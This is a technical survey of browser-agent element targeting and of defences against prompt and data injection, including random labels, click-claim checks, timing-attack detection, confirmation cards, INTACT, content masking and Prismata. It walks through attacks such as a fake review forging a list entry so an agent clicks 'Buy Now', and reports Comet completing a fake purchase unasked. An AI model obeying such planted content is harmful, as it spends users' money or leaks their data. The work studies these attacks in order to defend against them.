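The fake review works only if its author knows in advance that "Buy Now" will be `ref_2`. ChatGPT Atlas prevented this by generating random labels at runtime, and Choi and colleagues give `ref_4af2b1c9` as an example. If the shop's list used such labels, the harness would return an error even when the fake entry misled the model into answering `ref_2`, because that label would not be in its map.

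For their own test, Choi and colleagues replaced the element numbers with six-character labels. Their sample label mixes lower-case letters and digits, which suggests 36 possibilities for each character:

36⁶ = 2,176,782,336

A single guess therefore has about a 1 in 2.18 billion chance of matching the label for "Buy Now", if the harness picks its labels unpredictably. If a million agents read the review, each with freshly drawn labels, the chance of at least one match is about 1 in 2,200. Adding more guesses to the review helps the attacker little, because the model still has to pick the right one.

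In the test on web-page data, the attack success rate fell to 0% on all six models when the attacker did not guess the correct label. When the researchers gave the attacker the label, it rose to 60–100%. With the labels in place, the models still answered at least 97.8% of ordinary questions correctly. The older open models in the WebMirage tests could barely work with random codes, but this no longer seems to be a problem.

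A leaked random label may be more dangerous than a predictable number. Against four of the six models, the attack succeeded more often when the fake entry carried the correct random label than when it carried an ordinary number. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. The other two models were already at 100% with ordinary numbers. The random label may be more convincing because it looks like something only the harness could have written, but with about 15 attacks per model, the difference could also be chance.

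The harness must keep its element labels where page scripts cannot read them. If it writes them into the DOM as attributes, a third-party script can read the label for "Buy Now" and insert a fake entry that uses it. Someone who can only post a text review on the page cannot do this.

Random labels also leave several other routes open:

- Antigravity's list included coordinates, and a click at a forged position needs no label.
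- A look-alike button in an advertisement is a real element, so the harness gives it a valid label of its own.
- An instruction to press "Buy Now" can work without any label, because the model can find the correct one in the list.

Random labels also don't protect content that the agent reads as a whole. Choi and colleagues tested random field names in simulated email, banking and other office tools, and found that they reduced the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent included in a total. A reviewer could similarly forge extra reviews to distort the agent's summary.

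### Removing punctuation from page text

The harness could instead remove the characters that make a review look like a list entry. Deleting only square brackets is not enough, because models accept inexact copies of a list entry. Choi and colleagues removed a wide range of quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text.

The table compares this with random labels on the same web-page data.

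| Model | Attack success: random labels, no correct guess | Attack success: punctuation removed | Ordinary accuracy: no defence | Ordinary accuracy: punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 8.3% | 97.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 26.7% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 67.2% |
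| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 18.3% | 97.8% | 80.6% |

Accuracy falls because legitimate text also relies on punctuation. Web addresses and file paths stop working without it, and a review that quotes a model number in brackets may become harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues call the defence impractical for this reason.

Random labels are the better choice for a list of page elements because they stopped more attacks than removing punctuation did, without the loss of accuracy. Removing punctuation might still suit a narrow field that never needs punctuation, such as a reviewer's username, but it is a poor fit for the free text in reviews.

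### Comparing the model's claim with the element

The fake review makes the model describe one button and name the identifier of another. A harness can detect this if it requires a description with every click. On the shop page, the misled model might send:

```
action: left_click
target: ref_2
role: button
name: "Read More"
```

The harness looks up `ref_2` and reads the element's role and name from the browser. It finds a button named "Buy Now", which doesn't match the name specified in the model's output, so it cancels the click and captures the page again. For a link or a form, the harness can also compare the address the model's output specifies with the one the element would use.

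The table applies this check to several problems from earlier sections.

| Problem | Model's claim | Element found | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake review reuses `ref_2` | Button "Read More" | Button "Buy Now" | Stops the click |
| A stored XPath leads to a different button | Button "Next Page" | Button "Previous Page" | Stops the click |
| The model picks the paging button for kettles | Button "Next Page" | Button "Next Page" | Allows the click |
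| An advertisement contains a look-alike button | Button "Next Page" | Button "Next Page", in the advertiser's frame | Stops the click only if the harness also compares frames |
| A review persuades the model to buy | Button "Buy Now" | Button "Buy Now" | Allows the click |
| An altered photo changes the model's preference | Link to the attacker's kettle | The same link | Allows the click |

The check detects a mismatch between the model's description and the element the harness selected, but not a bad decision by the model about a correctly identified element.

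An attacker who knows about the check could give the fake entry the same name as the real button. A fake entry named "Buy Now" would no longer be disguised, and a model summarising reviews has no reason to press it. The attack would work better on a site where a button named "Continue" places the order. Comparing destinations helps if the button submits a form, but many buttons, including "Next Page" in the shop's HTML, run a script and have no address to compare.

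No published study appears to have measured this comparison on its own. The main unknown is how often the check would stop correct clicks, for example because the model shortened a long button name.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest measured defence, a classifier for agents that click by coordinates. The classifier crops the screenshot around the click and compares the crop with pictures of permitted and restricted controls. Separately, it compares the model's stated reasoning with descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. It never compares the control with the reasoning directly.

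Liu and colleagues tested this check on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks for each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks, but also 11.2% of the correct ones. If those false alarms were independent, they would interrupt about 70% of ten-click tasks in which the agent made no mistake. That seems too many for everyday browsing, though the check may be acceptable for a few sensitive controls.

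The classifier also has trouble with neutral buttons such as "Send" or "Confirm". In 20 scenarios where harmful and harmless buttons looked the same, the picture comparison caught none of the harmful clicks. The text comparison caught all of them because the harmful purpose, such as sending stolen keys, was explicit in the reasoning. If the fake review misled the model, the purpose given in its reasoning would be harmless.

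Other systems include parts of the comparison. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a harness that can take an expected label when it converts a screenshot position into an element. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a second model that must identify what is under the click marker and point out any contradiction with the agent's stated action. Unlike a character comparison, a second model can recognise that "More reviews" and "Next Page" mean much the same, but it can also misread the screen.

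Han makes a related check after the click. If nothing on the page changes, the harness reports to the model which element was at that position and whether it was clickable. This helps with a missed link but comes too late to prevent a mistaken purchase. Han also found that accurate feedback alone did not change the model's behaviour, and added limits that the harness enforces. The harness should likewise block a click when the check beforehand finds a mismatch, rather than only warn the model.

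### When the page changes before the click

Even a correct choice can become wrong while the model is computing its response. In computer security, this is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Jiang and colleagues compare it with a program that checks a file by name and then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker can make the name point to a different file. Operating systems reduce the risk by letting the program hold a reference to the file itself and by combining the check and the use into one operation.

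In April 2026, Xu measured the delay between screenshot and action for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks (*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*). The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

One of Xu's attacks used the delay between the screenshot and the click to modify a checkout page. A second after the screenshot, an invisible layer became active over the page. The agent clicked where it had seen "Place Order", and the layer sent the form to the attacker. The attack worked in all 15 trials for each of three tasks. It also worked in every trial with Qwen3.6-plus and in 91.1% of trials with GPT-4o, as expected, since it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

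The attacker in this test could run code in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious program or browser extension. That is far more power than a reviewer or an ordinary advertiser has, and such an attacker could probably do serious harm without an agent. The result shows what happens if someone can change the page at the right moment, but not that many people can do so.

Xu's proposed defence takes a second screenshot just before the click. It checks for changes in the area around the target, then the rest of the screen, then the list of open windows. This stopped all 180 attacks that used visible overlays or windows when Claude was the agent, added less than 0.1 seconds and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. But 44 of the 45 page-modification attacks still succeeded, because the two screenshots looked the same. Xu attributes the single interception to an unrelated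 browser animation. Xu suggests also comparing the DOM but did not test this.

The way the harness stores its target determines which page changes can redirect the click. The table assumes that the second and third methods include Playwright's check for anything covering the element.

| Change after the observation | Coordinates | Identifier tied to one element | Selector `#next`, resolved at the click |
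|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement pushes "Next Page" down | Clicks the advertisement | Clicks "Next Page" | Clicks "Next Page" |
| The shop replaces the button with an identical new one | Clicks the new button | Error | Clicks the new button |
| A script moves the id "next" to another button | Clicks the original button | Clicks the original button | Clicks the other button |
| An invisible layer covers the button | Clicks the layer | Error | Error |
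| The button stays but now does something else | Clicks it | Clicks it | Clicks it |

An identifier tied to one element is the safest default, because none of these changes causes a click on a different element. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* describes a harness that resolves a selector just before clicking and confirms the intended element is on top. If this fails, the harness tries another click method, so a developer copying the design should make sure the fallback repeats the check.

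Tests by Jiang and colleagues support the first row. They ran ten open-source agents on nine synthetic pages and five real websites. When the layout changed, every agent that clicked by coordinates failed, while the three that acted on elements directly did not. One of the agents that failed, Midscene, had read the page's structure, but this did not help because its harness had reduced the chosen element to coordinates.

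None of the ten agents handled cases where the element stayed in place but its meaning changed. In one case, the user authorized a ticket purchase of up to $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. The "Buy" button was still the right element, but the agent should not have clicked it after the price changed.

To detect both kinds of change, Jiang and colleagues attached monitors to the page when the agent observed it. The monitors recorded changes to the page's structure, text, important attributes and layout. Just before each action, the harness checked the record and cancelled the action if anything had changed. In tests of one agent on 14 cases, with ten runs per case, this reduced the share of cases with a successful attack from 100% to 0%. A warning in the model's instructions made no measurable difference.

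About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the click. If the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a five-second range, an attacker who picks one moment to change the page has at most a 2.6% chance (0.13 ÷ 5) of hitting that gap. In practice, two timing strategies succeeded in 2 and 3 of 1,000 trials.

False alarms are probably the larger drawback. A rotating advertisement or live counter can cancel an unrelated click, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often this happens. A harness could check only what the decision depended on, such as the button's identity, name and destination, and the price if the user set a limit. That should cause fewer interruptions, but the developer must know which details matter.

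Browsers could close the remaining gap with a conditional click, which would go ahead only if the element still met stated conditions. Jiang and colleagues propose this, along with a way to freeze part of a page briefly. Browsers do not yet offer either to outside programs.

### What a confirmation should show

When the harness cannot verify the chosen element itself, it can ask the user. During the fake-review attack, Claude in Chrome told the user that Claude wanted to click on the website but didn't name the button. A user who had asked for a summary of that page would expect some clicks there, and couldn't tell from the message whether the button was "Next Page" or "Buy Now".

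Adding the model's explanation would not solve this. The model has mistaken the element for one that opens the rest of a review, and its explanation would repeat that mistake to the user as a reason to approve. A second model may not help either. In the office-tool tests by Choi and colleagues, a checking model sent 14 of 108 data injection attacks to a person for review, and gave the real reason in only one of those 14.

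The button's label is also unreliable if the site is malicious. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe a page whose "Save draft" button transfers money. They propose instead a card that the harness builds from the chosen element and its form. For this button, the card shows a transfer of 5,000, the recipient's address and a warning that the user never mentioned the amount or the address. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page cannot alter it, and "Deny" is the default.

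Irshad and colleagues compared the card with a message based on the button's label, using 13 attack scenarios and 11 ordinary ones.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Card based on the actual element and form | 0% | 78% |

A program simulated the user and rejected every action that the card marked as high-risk, so the 0% shows that the card's warnings covered the attacks, but not whether people would heed them. The 72% also depends on the program's fixed rule of refusing only if the label contained an alarming word unrelated to the task. The comparison still shows that a label can hide information that a user would need in order to refuse.

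*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an interface that restates the request and explains what the pending action would complete, given the earlier steps. Reviewers understood the situation better and decided faster with it than with a log of the same evidence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be confident about that difference.

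For the click caused by the fake review, a useful message might be:

```
Press: button "Buy Now", on the shop's own page
Effect: order 1 kettle for £24, using your saved card
Your request: summarise the reviews
```

The first line comes from the harness's lookup, the second from the form the button submits, and the third from the user's typed request. The model writes none of these lines. If the button runs a script and the harness cannot determine the script's effect, the message should state that the effect is unknown.

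Approval should cover only the action shown to the user. In one of Irshad and colleagues' scenarios, the page showed the correct recipient during approval and replaced it as the form was submitted. The harness compared the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and cancelled the transfer. In the shop, the same comparison would stop an order if the price or delivery address changed after the user pressed "Approve".

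## Limiting what page content can cause

The checks before a click stop some attacks, but they allow a click on "Buy Now" even if text in a review caused the model to choose it. Other defences assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and limit what it can cause. To do this, the harness needs a record of who wrote each part of the page, so that a stranger's review has less influence than the shop's own content.

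### Why the address is a poor guide to authorship

Browsers attribute an element to an outside company only if it is inside that company's frame or loads something from that company's server. They treat everything else in the main document as the shop's, including anything other companies' scripts add, such as a "Special offer" button that a marketing company's script puts beside the kettle.

In September 2026, Iqbal measured how common this is by loading the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites and recording which script created or changed each element. On average, the browser's rule attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while the new record attributed 22.7%. Across all the pages, the rule missed 58.7% of third-party elements, and 86% of pages had at least one that it missed. Many of the missed elements were controls that an agent might use:

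| What the third-party element can do | Share missed by the browser's rule | Pages with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept typed text | 90.3% | 41.4% |
| Submit a form | 92.2% | 27.6% |
| Open a link or page | 75.6% | 65.0% |

The 58.7% also includes elements that the site wrote and a third-party script later changed, even if the script only attached a click handler. Iqbal distinguishes companies by domain name, so Sam's Club's own image domain, samsclubimages.com, counts as a third party. This probably inflates the figure somewhat. Even so, an agent that trusts everything in the main document will trust many controls that the site's owner did not write.

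### What Chrome does with unrelated frames

Google's agent in Chrome filters content by address. Parker describes a design with two lists of origins for each task. The agent may only read content from origins on the first list, but may read, click and type on origins on the second. A separate component, which does not receive untrusted web content, decides which origins are relevant. The model does not receive content from a frame whose origin is on neither list, so in the shop example the agent would not see the advertisement.

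That was the design in December 2025, but Parker adds that the first version tracked only the list of origins where the agent could act. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). When they asked Chrome's agent to summarise a page, it also read frames from other origins. The simpler first version could explain this, or Chrome may have classified the frames as relevant to the summary.

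Google restated the principle in August. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task, but gives no further detail about frames.

Even complete frame filtering would not stop the fake review or the marketing company's button, because both are in the shop's main document. In Chrome, a second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal, using only metadata about the action. It might catch the click prompted by the fake review if the metadata includes the real button's name, "Buy Now".

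### How INTACT plans a task

In October 2026, Iqbal presented INTACT, a harness that limits what any single element can make an agent do. It runs on an ordinary copy of Chromium and needs no help from the websites it visits.

INTACT first records who made each element. Before the page's own scripts run, it wraps the browser functions that create, insert and change elements. Each time a script calls one of these functions, the wrapper identifies the script and records its owner. If the wrapper cannot identify the script, INTACT treats the element as untrusted. The wrappers run alongside the page's scripts, so a hostile script could tamper with them. Iqbal assumes this does not happen, and notes that building the recording into the browser would make the assumption unnecessary.

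INTACT then derives which actions each element allows from its tag, attributes and surroundings. A button allows a click unless it is disabled. A paragraph allows a click only if it is inside a link or a button. INTACT lets the agent read an element type the site invented, but not click it unless the site has given it a role such as "button".

The model starts planning only after this. Asking about every element separately could take thousands of calls, since IMDb's home page alone has 3,355 visible elements. INTACT therefore divides the page into pieces of about 1,500 characters, asks the model which ones matter for the task, and has it choose one.

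INTACT then goes through that piece one element at a time. For each element, the model receives:

- the user's request;
- the element's own tag, text and main attributes;
- a log of the operations chosen so far, without any other element's text;
- a note on whether the element is inside a form.

The log might show, for example, that the model chose to type into a field two elements earlier in the same form, which helps the model recognise the current element as the search button. The model outputs whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click, type or select.

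The model never receives or returns an element identifier. Ordinary code attaches each answer to the element it describes, so an answer about one element cannot cause a click on another. Before acting, the harness checks that the element allows the operation. If a third party created or changed the element, the harness also prompts the user for permission.

### The fake review, one element at a time

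Suppose the user asks INTACT to load more reviews, and the page contains the review with the false "Read More" entry for `ref_2`. In the worst case, the model believes everything the review says:

| Element the model sees | Model's answer | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy Now" button | The task does not need it | Nothing |
| The fake review | Click | Rejects the click, because the paragraph does not allow one |
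| "Next Page" button | Click | Clicks "Next Page" |

The false identifier has no effect because the model's answer does not include an identifier. The review also cannot change the decision about "Buy Now", which the model makes earlier and without the review's text.

The review can still interfere with the task. Its text may lead INTACT to choose the wrong piece of the page, because the model reads whole pieces when it makes that choice. The mistaken click on the review also goes into the log, where it may affect later answers. Iqbal acknowledges that an attacker can make the agent fail in these ways but leaves the problem to future work.

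INTACT doesn't request permission in this example because it trusts everything the shop's own server delivers, including a review written by a stranger. If the shop let reviewers add links, a reviewer could include a link and tell the agent to click it, and the agent might do so without INTACT asking the user.

INTACT has a similar gap when the shop's own script fetches and displays text from another company, because it attributes that text to the shop. Iqbal suggests marking a script as untrusted once it has received third-party data, but has not built this.

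Planning one element at a time also protects information elsewhere on the page. In one of Iqbal's examples, a payment company's frame on a checkout page contains a hidden field for the names of the items in the cart. A planner that read the whole page typed the names into the field. INTACT's planner could not, because the cart's contents were not in the model's input when it decided what to do with the field.

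### Results on 1,091 real pages

Iqbal tested INTACT on saved copies of 1,091 real pages, adding one attack to each. For comparison, a conventional planner received the whole page and made its plan in a single call.

Both planners used gpt-6-luna, which Iqbal had told to obey injected instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task. The results therefore show what a misled model can cause, but they don't measure how often injected instructions mislead a model under normal conditions.

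An attack counted as successful if the plan included the step the attacker wanted, or any other step on an element the attacker had added. The table combines Iqbal's results by type of attack.

| Type of attack | Number | Whole-page planner | INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs the agent to someone else's element | 545 | 404 (74.1%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Uses the attacker's own element in the main document | 273 | 216 (79.1%) | 119 (43.6%) |
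| Uses the attacker's own element in a separate frame | 273 | 177 (64.8%) | 13 (4.8%) |
| **All attacks** | 1,091 | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%) |

INTACT almost completely stopped the first type, which includes a note telling the agent to press another party's button. In the eight exceptions, the model proposed clicking the note itself, which the harness would have rejected because the note was plain text.

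Attacks that used the attacker's own element got through more often because the model receives such an element together with its instructions. In 101 of these 132 cases, the planner proposed clicking a "Continue" button that the attacker had added. Without the rest of the page, the button looked like the next step in a form.

These attacks also included a request for the agent to copy information from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's field. INTACT's planner never copied it, while the whole-page planner did in 345 of 546 cases.

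None of the 140 attacks could go further than a request for the user's permission. Iqbal didn't test whether people would refuse. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore warnings, and that frequent requests make them less careful.

INTACT would at least ask rarely. On the same pages without attacks, 979 of the 1,091 tasks involved no third-party element. In 58 of the other 112, the third party was a cookie-consent service. In 22, it was a second domain belonging to the site itself, so asking would have been unnecessary.

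Iqbal's attacks used written instructions, not false entries in an element list. The prediction that INTACT would stop the fake review is therefore based on INTACT's design and has not been tested directly.

### What this protection costs

INTACT needs many more model calls and makes most of them one after another. The first three rows of the table give medians per task.

| | Whole-page planner | INTACT |
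|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 55 |
| Planning time | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |
| Cost | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |
| Plans judged inappropriate | 4.9% | 10.0% |

The extra cost is about a quarter of a cent, but most users would notice a wait of more than a minute. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut planning time to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

The quality ratings are less certain. The same model wrote and judged the plans, and its judgments were inconclusive for about a third of them. It judged them only by the elements they used, and nobody carried them out. On 3.7% of tasks, it rated the whole-page plan appropriate but not INTACT's.

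INTACT's planner also cannot compare elements. If the user asks for the cheapest kettle, the model receives each price in a separate call, and the log does not pass prices to later calls. Ordinary code could compare the prices, but it could not make a vaguer comparison, such as which kettle best suits a small kitchen.

Choosing one piece of the page causes further omissions. INTACT's plans lacked 530 of the 1,752 steps in the whole-page plans, and about half of the missing steps were outside the chosen piece. Another 150 only answered cookie or consent dialogs, so their absence didn't matter.

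### Hiding strangers' text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes a defence that prevents the main model from reading any untrusted text. The site's owner labels the regions whose content they cannot vouch for, such as reviews and advertisements. The researchers needed 15–30 selectors per site to label GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand.

The harness replaces each labelled region with a placeholder. If the agent needs information from a hidden review, it sends a question to a second model, which reads only that review. The second model must answer with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. In the shop, the agent could use this to check whether each review is positive and count the yes answers. The false "Read More" entry would never reach the main model because none of the permitted answers can contain it.

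A written summary of the reviews would require free text. The system allows free text only as a fallback, and the user must approve it before the main model receives it. In tests on GitLab, agents could not complete four of the 41 kinds of task without free text.

Agents completed about as many tasks with this defence as without it on ten specially built websites. The typical cost was 1.05–1.84 times as high, depending on the model and the kind of task. Around 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less irrelevant content to distract it.

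Hidden text can still make the second model give a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project named "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks the second model about each one in turn and takes the first "yes". If an attacker's project name makes the second model answer "yes", the agent sends the invitation from the wrong project.

### Restricting content by its likely author

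*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to infer who wrote each part of a page, so the site's owner doesn't have to label anything. The model works down the DOM one level at a time and labels each element before reading its contents. A heading such as "Reviews" or a class name such as "review-card" suggests that users wrote the content below it. The model then gives everything in that branch the same label without reading it.

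Prismata also uses a model to judge whether the task needs each control, such as a button, link or field. The model receives the user's request and the chain of elements that contains the control, but not the rest of the page. Ordinary code then removes content the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted content read-only and blocks irrelevant controls.

If the user asks for a summary of the reviews, Prismata should leave the reviews readable and block "Buy Now". The fake review might still mislead the agent's model into returning `ref_2`, but the harness would block the click.

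Villa and colleagues tested Prismata against three kinds of pop-up attack on an agent using GPT-5.4-mini. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without attacks, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, which is a small effect on an agent that already failed most tasks.

In a comparison on 20 tasks, the labelling raised the time for model requests from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds and the cost from $1.11 to $1.62. Prismata also covers only text, so it would not stop an altered kettle photo from influencing the agent's choice.

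### The effect of one wrong label

Both labelling systems depend on finding the attacker's text. Untrusted Content Masking tests what happens when a label is wrong by marking one untrusted element on GitLab as trusted. That element is the issue description, which contains the attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 8% |
| Masking with correct labels | 0% |
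| Masking with one wrong label | 6% |

The test had only 12 attacker goals, so the difference between 6% and 8% means little. One wrong label broke the guarantee and reduced protection to roughly that of a written warning.

Such errors are likely if a model does the labelling. The same researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer labels from pages with their text removed. It missed about 7% of the untrusted groups of elements on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab, but none on Reddit.

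Villa and colleagues compared Prismata's labels with an expert's on 20 pages. The expert agreed with more than 93% of Prismata's decisions to let an element through, with each of the six labelling models. They warn that such averages don't rule out a single serious mistake, although Prismata's limits on controls may still contain the damage.

Iqbal objects that both systems still give what remains of the page to one planner, so any text they miss can influence every decision. INTACT limits the effect of missed text but treats the shop's reviews as the shop's own content. The table compares the three systems on the shop page, based on their designs.

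| | INTACT | Untrusted Content Masking | Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How it identifies untrusted content** | Records which script wrote each element | Uses labels from the owner or a model | Infers the author from the page's structure |
| **The fake review** | Its text stays out of decisions about other elements, though a click on it enters the log | Hidden from the main model | Readable if the task needs it, but "Buy Now" should be blocked |
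| **A button added by a marketing company's script** | Asks the user before clicking | Hidden only if a label covers it | Restricted if the structure reveals its author or the task doesn't need it |
| **Comparing the shop's own kettles** | Not possible in the planner | Possible | Possible |

Iqbal suggests giving INTACT's record of authorship to other defences, which would help them find content written by third-party scripts. Those defences would still need labels for reviews that come from the shop's own server.

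### General defences against false data

Choi and colleagues tested whether general-purpose defences for AI agents can stop data injection. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tools for Slack, file storage, email, banking and travel. None of the tasks involved clicking on web pages, so the results show how each type of defence handles false data but not how well it would protect a browser agent.

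The agent used GPT-5.2 and faced 108 data injection attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Input guardrail | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Output guardrail | Checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan-then-execute | Plans the steps before reading untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Two models | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
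| Normal data-flow tracking | Labels untrusted data and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Sandboxing | Allows only actions that fit set rules | 22.2% |
| Strict data-flow tracking | Also tracks how untrusted data influences decisions | 0% |

For comparison, the random field names from the previous section left the rate at 28.7%.

The two guardrails made little difference against data injections because these attacks lack the signs that the guardrails check for. The input guardrail detected 326 of 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contain no suspicious commands. The output guardrail often checked an action that fitted the user's request, such as replying to an email, and did not detect that the sender's address was false.

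A fixed plan has a similar weakness. If the plan is to find a colleague's latest email and follow the link in it, a forged email can supply a different link without changing the plan.

The two-model design stopped about half of the attacks that succeeded without a defence. The model that chose the actions did not read the untrusted text, but the other model still extracted false values from it. Untrusted Content Masking has the same weakness when hidden text causes a wrong answer.

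Sandboxing stopped attacks when its rules covered the detail the attacker had changed. For example, a rule that permits payments only to known recipients would stop a payment to a new account. With sandboxing, the agent still completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. But more than a fifth of attacks broke no rule, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate sufficiently detailed rules automatically and accurately.

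Data-flow tracking follows untrusted data through the agent's work. If an account number comes from a stranger's email, it keeps its untrusted label when the agent copies it into a payment, so a rule can block the payment. The normal version failed partly because a software bug dropped the label when the second model extracted a value, so its 23.1% result is weak evidence of how well a correct version would work.

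Strict tracking also covers indirect influence. If an untrusted message determines which of two trusted accounts the agent pays, the choice counts as untrusted. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks.

The loss could be just as severe on web pages. Choi and colleagues warn that detailed tracking often makes agents less useful when they have to interpret large, loosely structured data such as web pages. In the shop, the list of elements includes the reviews, so every click the model chooses after reading it could depend on a stranger's text. A strict rule would then block clicks on both "Next Page" and "Buy Now", unless the harness could show that the reviews had not influenced the choice.

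## Choosing a targeting method and testing it

A strict selector stops when it no longer finds its target, while a model usually picks something and continues. Which failure is worse depends on the job. Four questions help a developer choose a method:

1. **Is the page known in advance?** If so, a person can choose each element beforehand and store a selector for it. If not, a model has to choose during the run.
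2. **Who else can write to the page?** If only the developer's own team can, wrong choices are accidents. If strangers can add text, the developer should keep that text out of the choice where possible. If other companies' scripts run on the page, even a good selector may lead to a substituted element, so the harness should compare the element with a stored description before clicking.
3. **Can the action be undone?** Loading more reviews does no harm, but a payment may be final. Before a final action, ordinary code should check the element and the values, and a person should approve them.
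4. **What does a stopped task cost?** The answer decides what happens when the target is missing. If a person can easily finish the task later, the program should stop. If stopping is expensive, the developer can prepare a second reviewed selector or keep someone on call.

When the answers conflict, the third question should take priority. A model should find the elements on an unfamiliar page, but a person should make the final click if it spends money.

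### Three cases

| | Nightly test of one's own site | Reading prices on unfamiliar shops | Paying in a signed-in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Page known?** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Other authors** | None, if the team uses fixed test data | Shops, reviewers, advertisers | Suppliers of scripts, sometimes other users |
| **Can it be undone?** | Yes, by resetting the test database | Reading changes nothing | Often not |
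| **Cost of stopping** | Someone investigates in the morning | One missing price | A delay, or a person pays instead |
| **Method** | Test ids or exact role locators | Semantic targeting with few permitted actions | Reviewed selectors, checks and approval |
| **Target missing** | Fail the test | Let the model retry, or skip the shop | Stop and tell the user |

A nightly test exists to reveal faults, so a failure is useful. If a new release accidentally removes the "Next Page" button, a test that finds a substitute may pass and hide the fault.

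For the price search, the developer can't prevent every wrong choice by the agent but can limit the damage. The agent should use a signed-out browser profile with no saved payment card. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking. The developer can also restrict which sites the browser contacts. According to Browserbase, version 4 of Stagehand blocks requests to forbidden domains before they leave the browser.

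The main remaining risk is a false price. If the harness records which element each price came from, ordinary code can discard a number that appeared in a review.

The developer can review every step of the payment in advance. The program should check the recipient and amount against the user's instructions, and it should never ask a model to find a replacement "Pay" button.

### Resolve once, then replay

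On a known page, a developer can still use a model to find each element once, before the program goes into regular use. For the shop page, the developer would call Stagehand's `observe` command with "find the button that loads more reviews", check the suggested element and save the result. In later runs, `act` would replay the saved result without a model.

The review should cover more than whether the right button lights up. The developer can replace the long positional XPath in the result with a shorter selector such as `#next`. The developer should also run the search on a copy of the page without strangers' content, so that a planted review or an altered photo cannot influence the saved choice. The saved record might look like this:

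```
step:       load more reviews
selector:   #next
expect:     exactly one match, button "Next Page", main page
if not:     stop
```

The last two lines need the developer's own code. They catch the kind of error that turned Zoom's telephone link into "Support".

During replay, Stagehand also skips the page snapshot and the pause for the page to settle, so the script may need its own wait for the button to appear.

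Browserbase's *Caching Actions* says version 3 could write actions to local files, which a team could keep in version control. Version 4 has no such store, so developers must save the returned action themselves.

Browserbase now goes further and recommends having a coding assistant write the whole script. According to its guide *Migrate v3 to v4*, the result is ordinary code that people can review, with selectors where the page is stable and model calls only where a step needs judgment. The review still matters, because the guide's own example clicks the first match for one link, which Playwright's documentation advises against.

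### Automatic caching is different

Browserbase also offers a cache that stores the model's choices automatically. This saves time and money, but nobody reviews the choices, and the page's authors can influence when the model runs again.

The cache matches a repeated request by its instruction, options and page content. If the content changes, Browserbase calls the model again and stores the new result. On the shop page, a new review could therefore cause the model to choose an element again, with that review in its input.

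Calling the model after a change is a sensible precaution against outdated selectors. Browserbase's *We built caching into Stagehand. Here's how it works* says, "A wrong cached click is worse than a slow click." This reasoning assumes that the model's new choice is trustworthy.

A developer can require several identical results before the cache starts reusing one. This filters out random mistakes, but not a planted review that misleads the model in the same way each time. Excluding the reviews with `ignoreLocators` would help, but calls that use it bypass the cache. Browserbase recommends the cache only for pages that show the same content on every run and contain no personal data, which rules out most signed-in accounts.

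### When the stored selector fails

Tools handle a broken selector differently. With Upstash, whose hosted browsers offer similar `observe` and `act` commands, the developer has to call `observe` again. Stagehand's `selfHeal` option has the model choose a new element, then retries the action once. Browserbase lists this option as on by default in version 3, so a developer who wants the script to stop instead has to switch it off.

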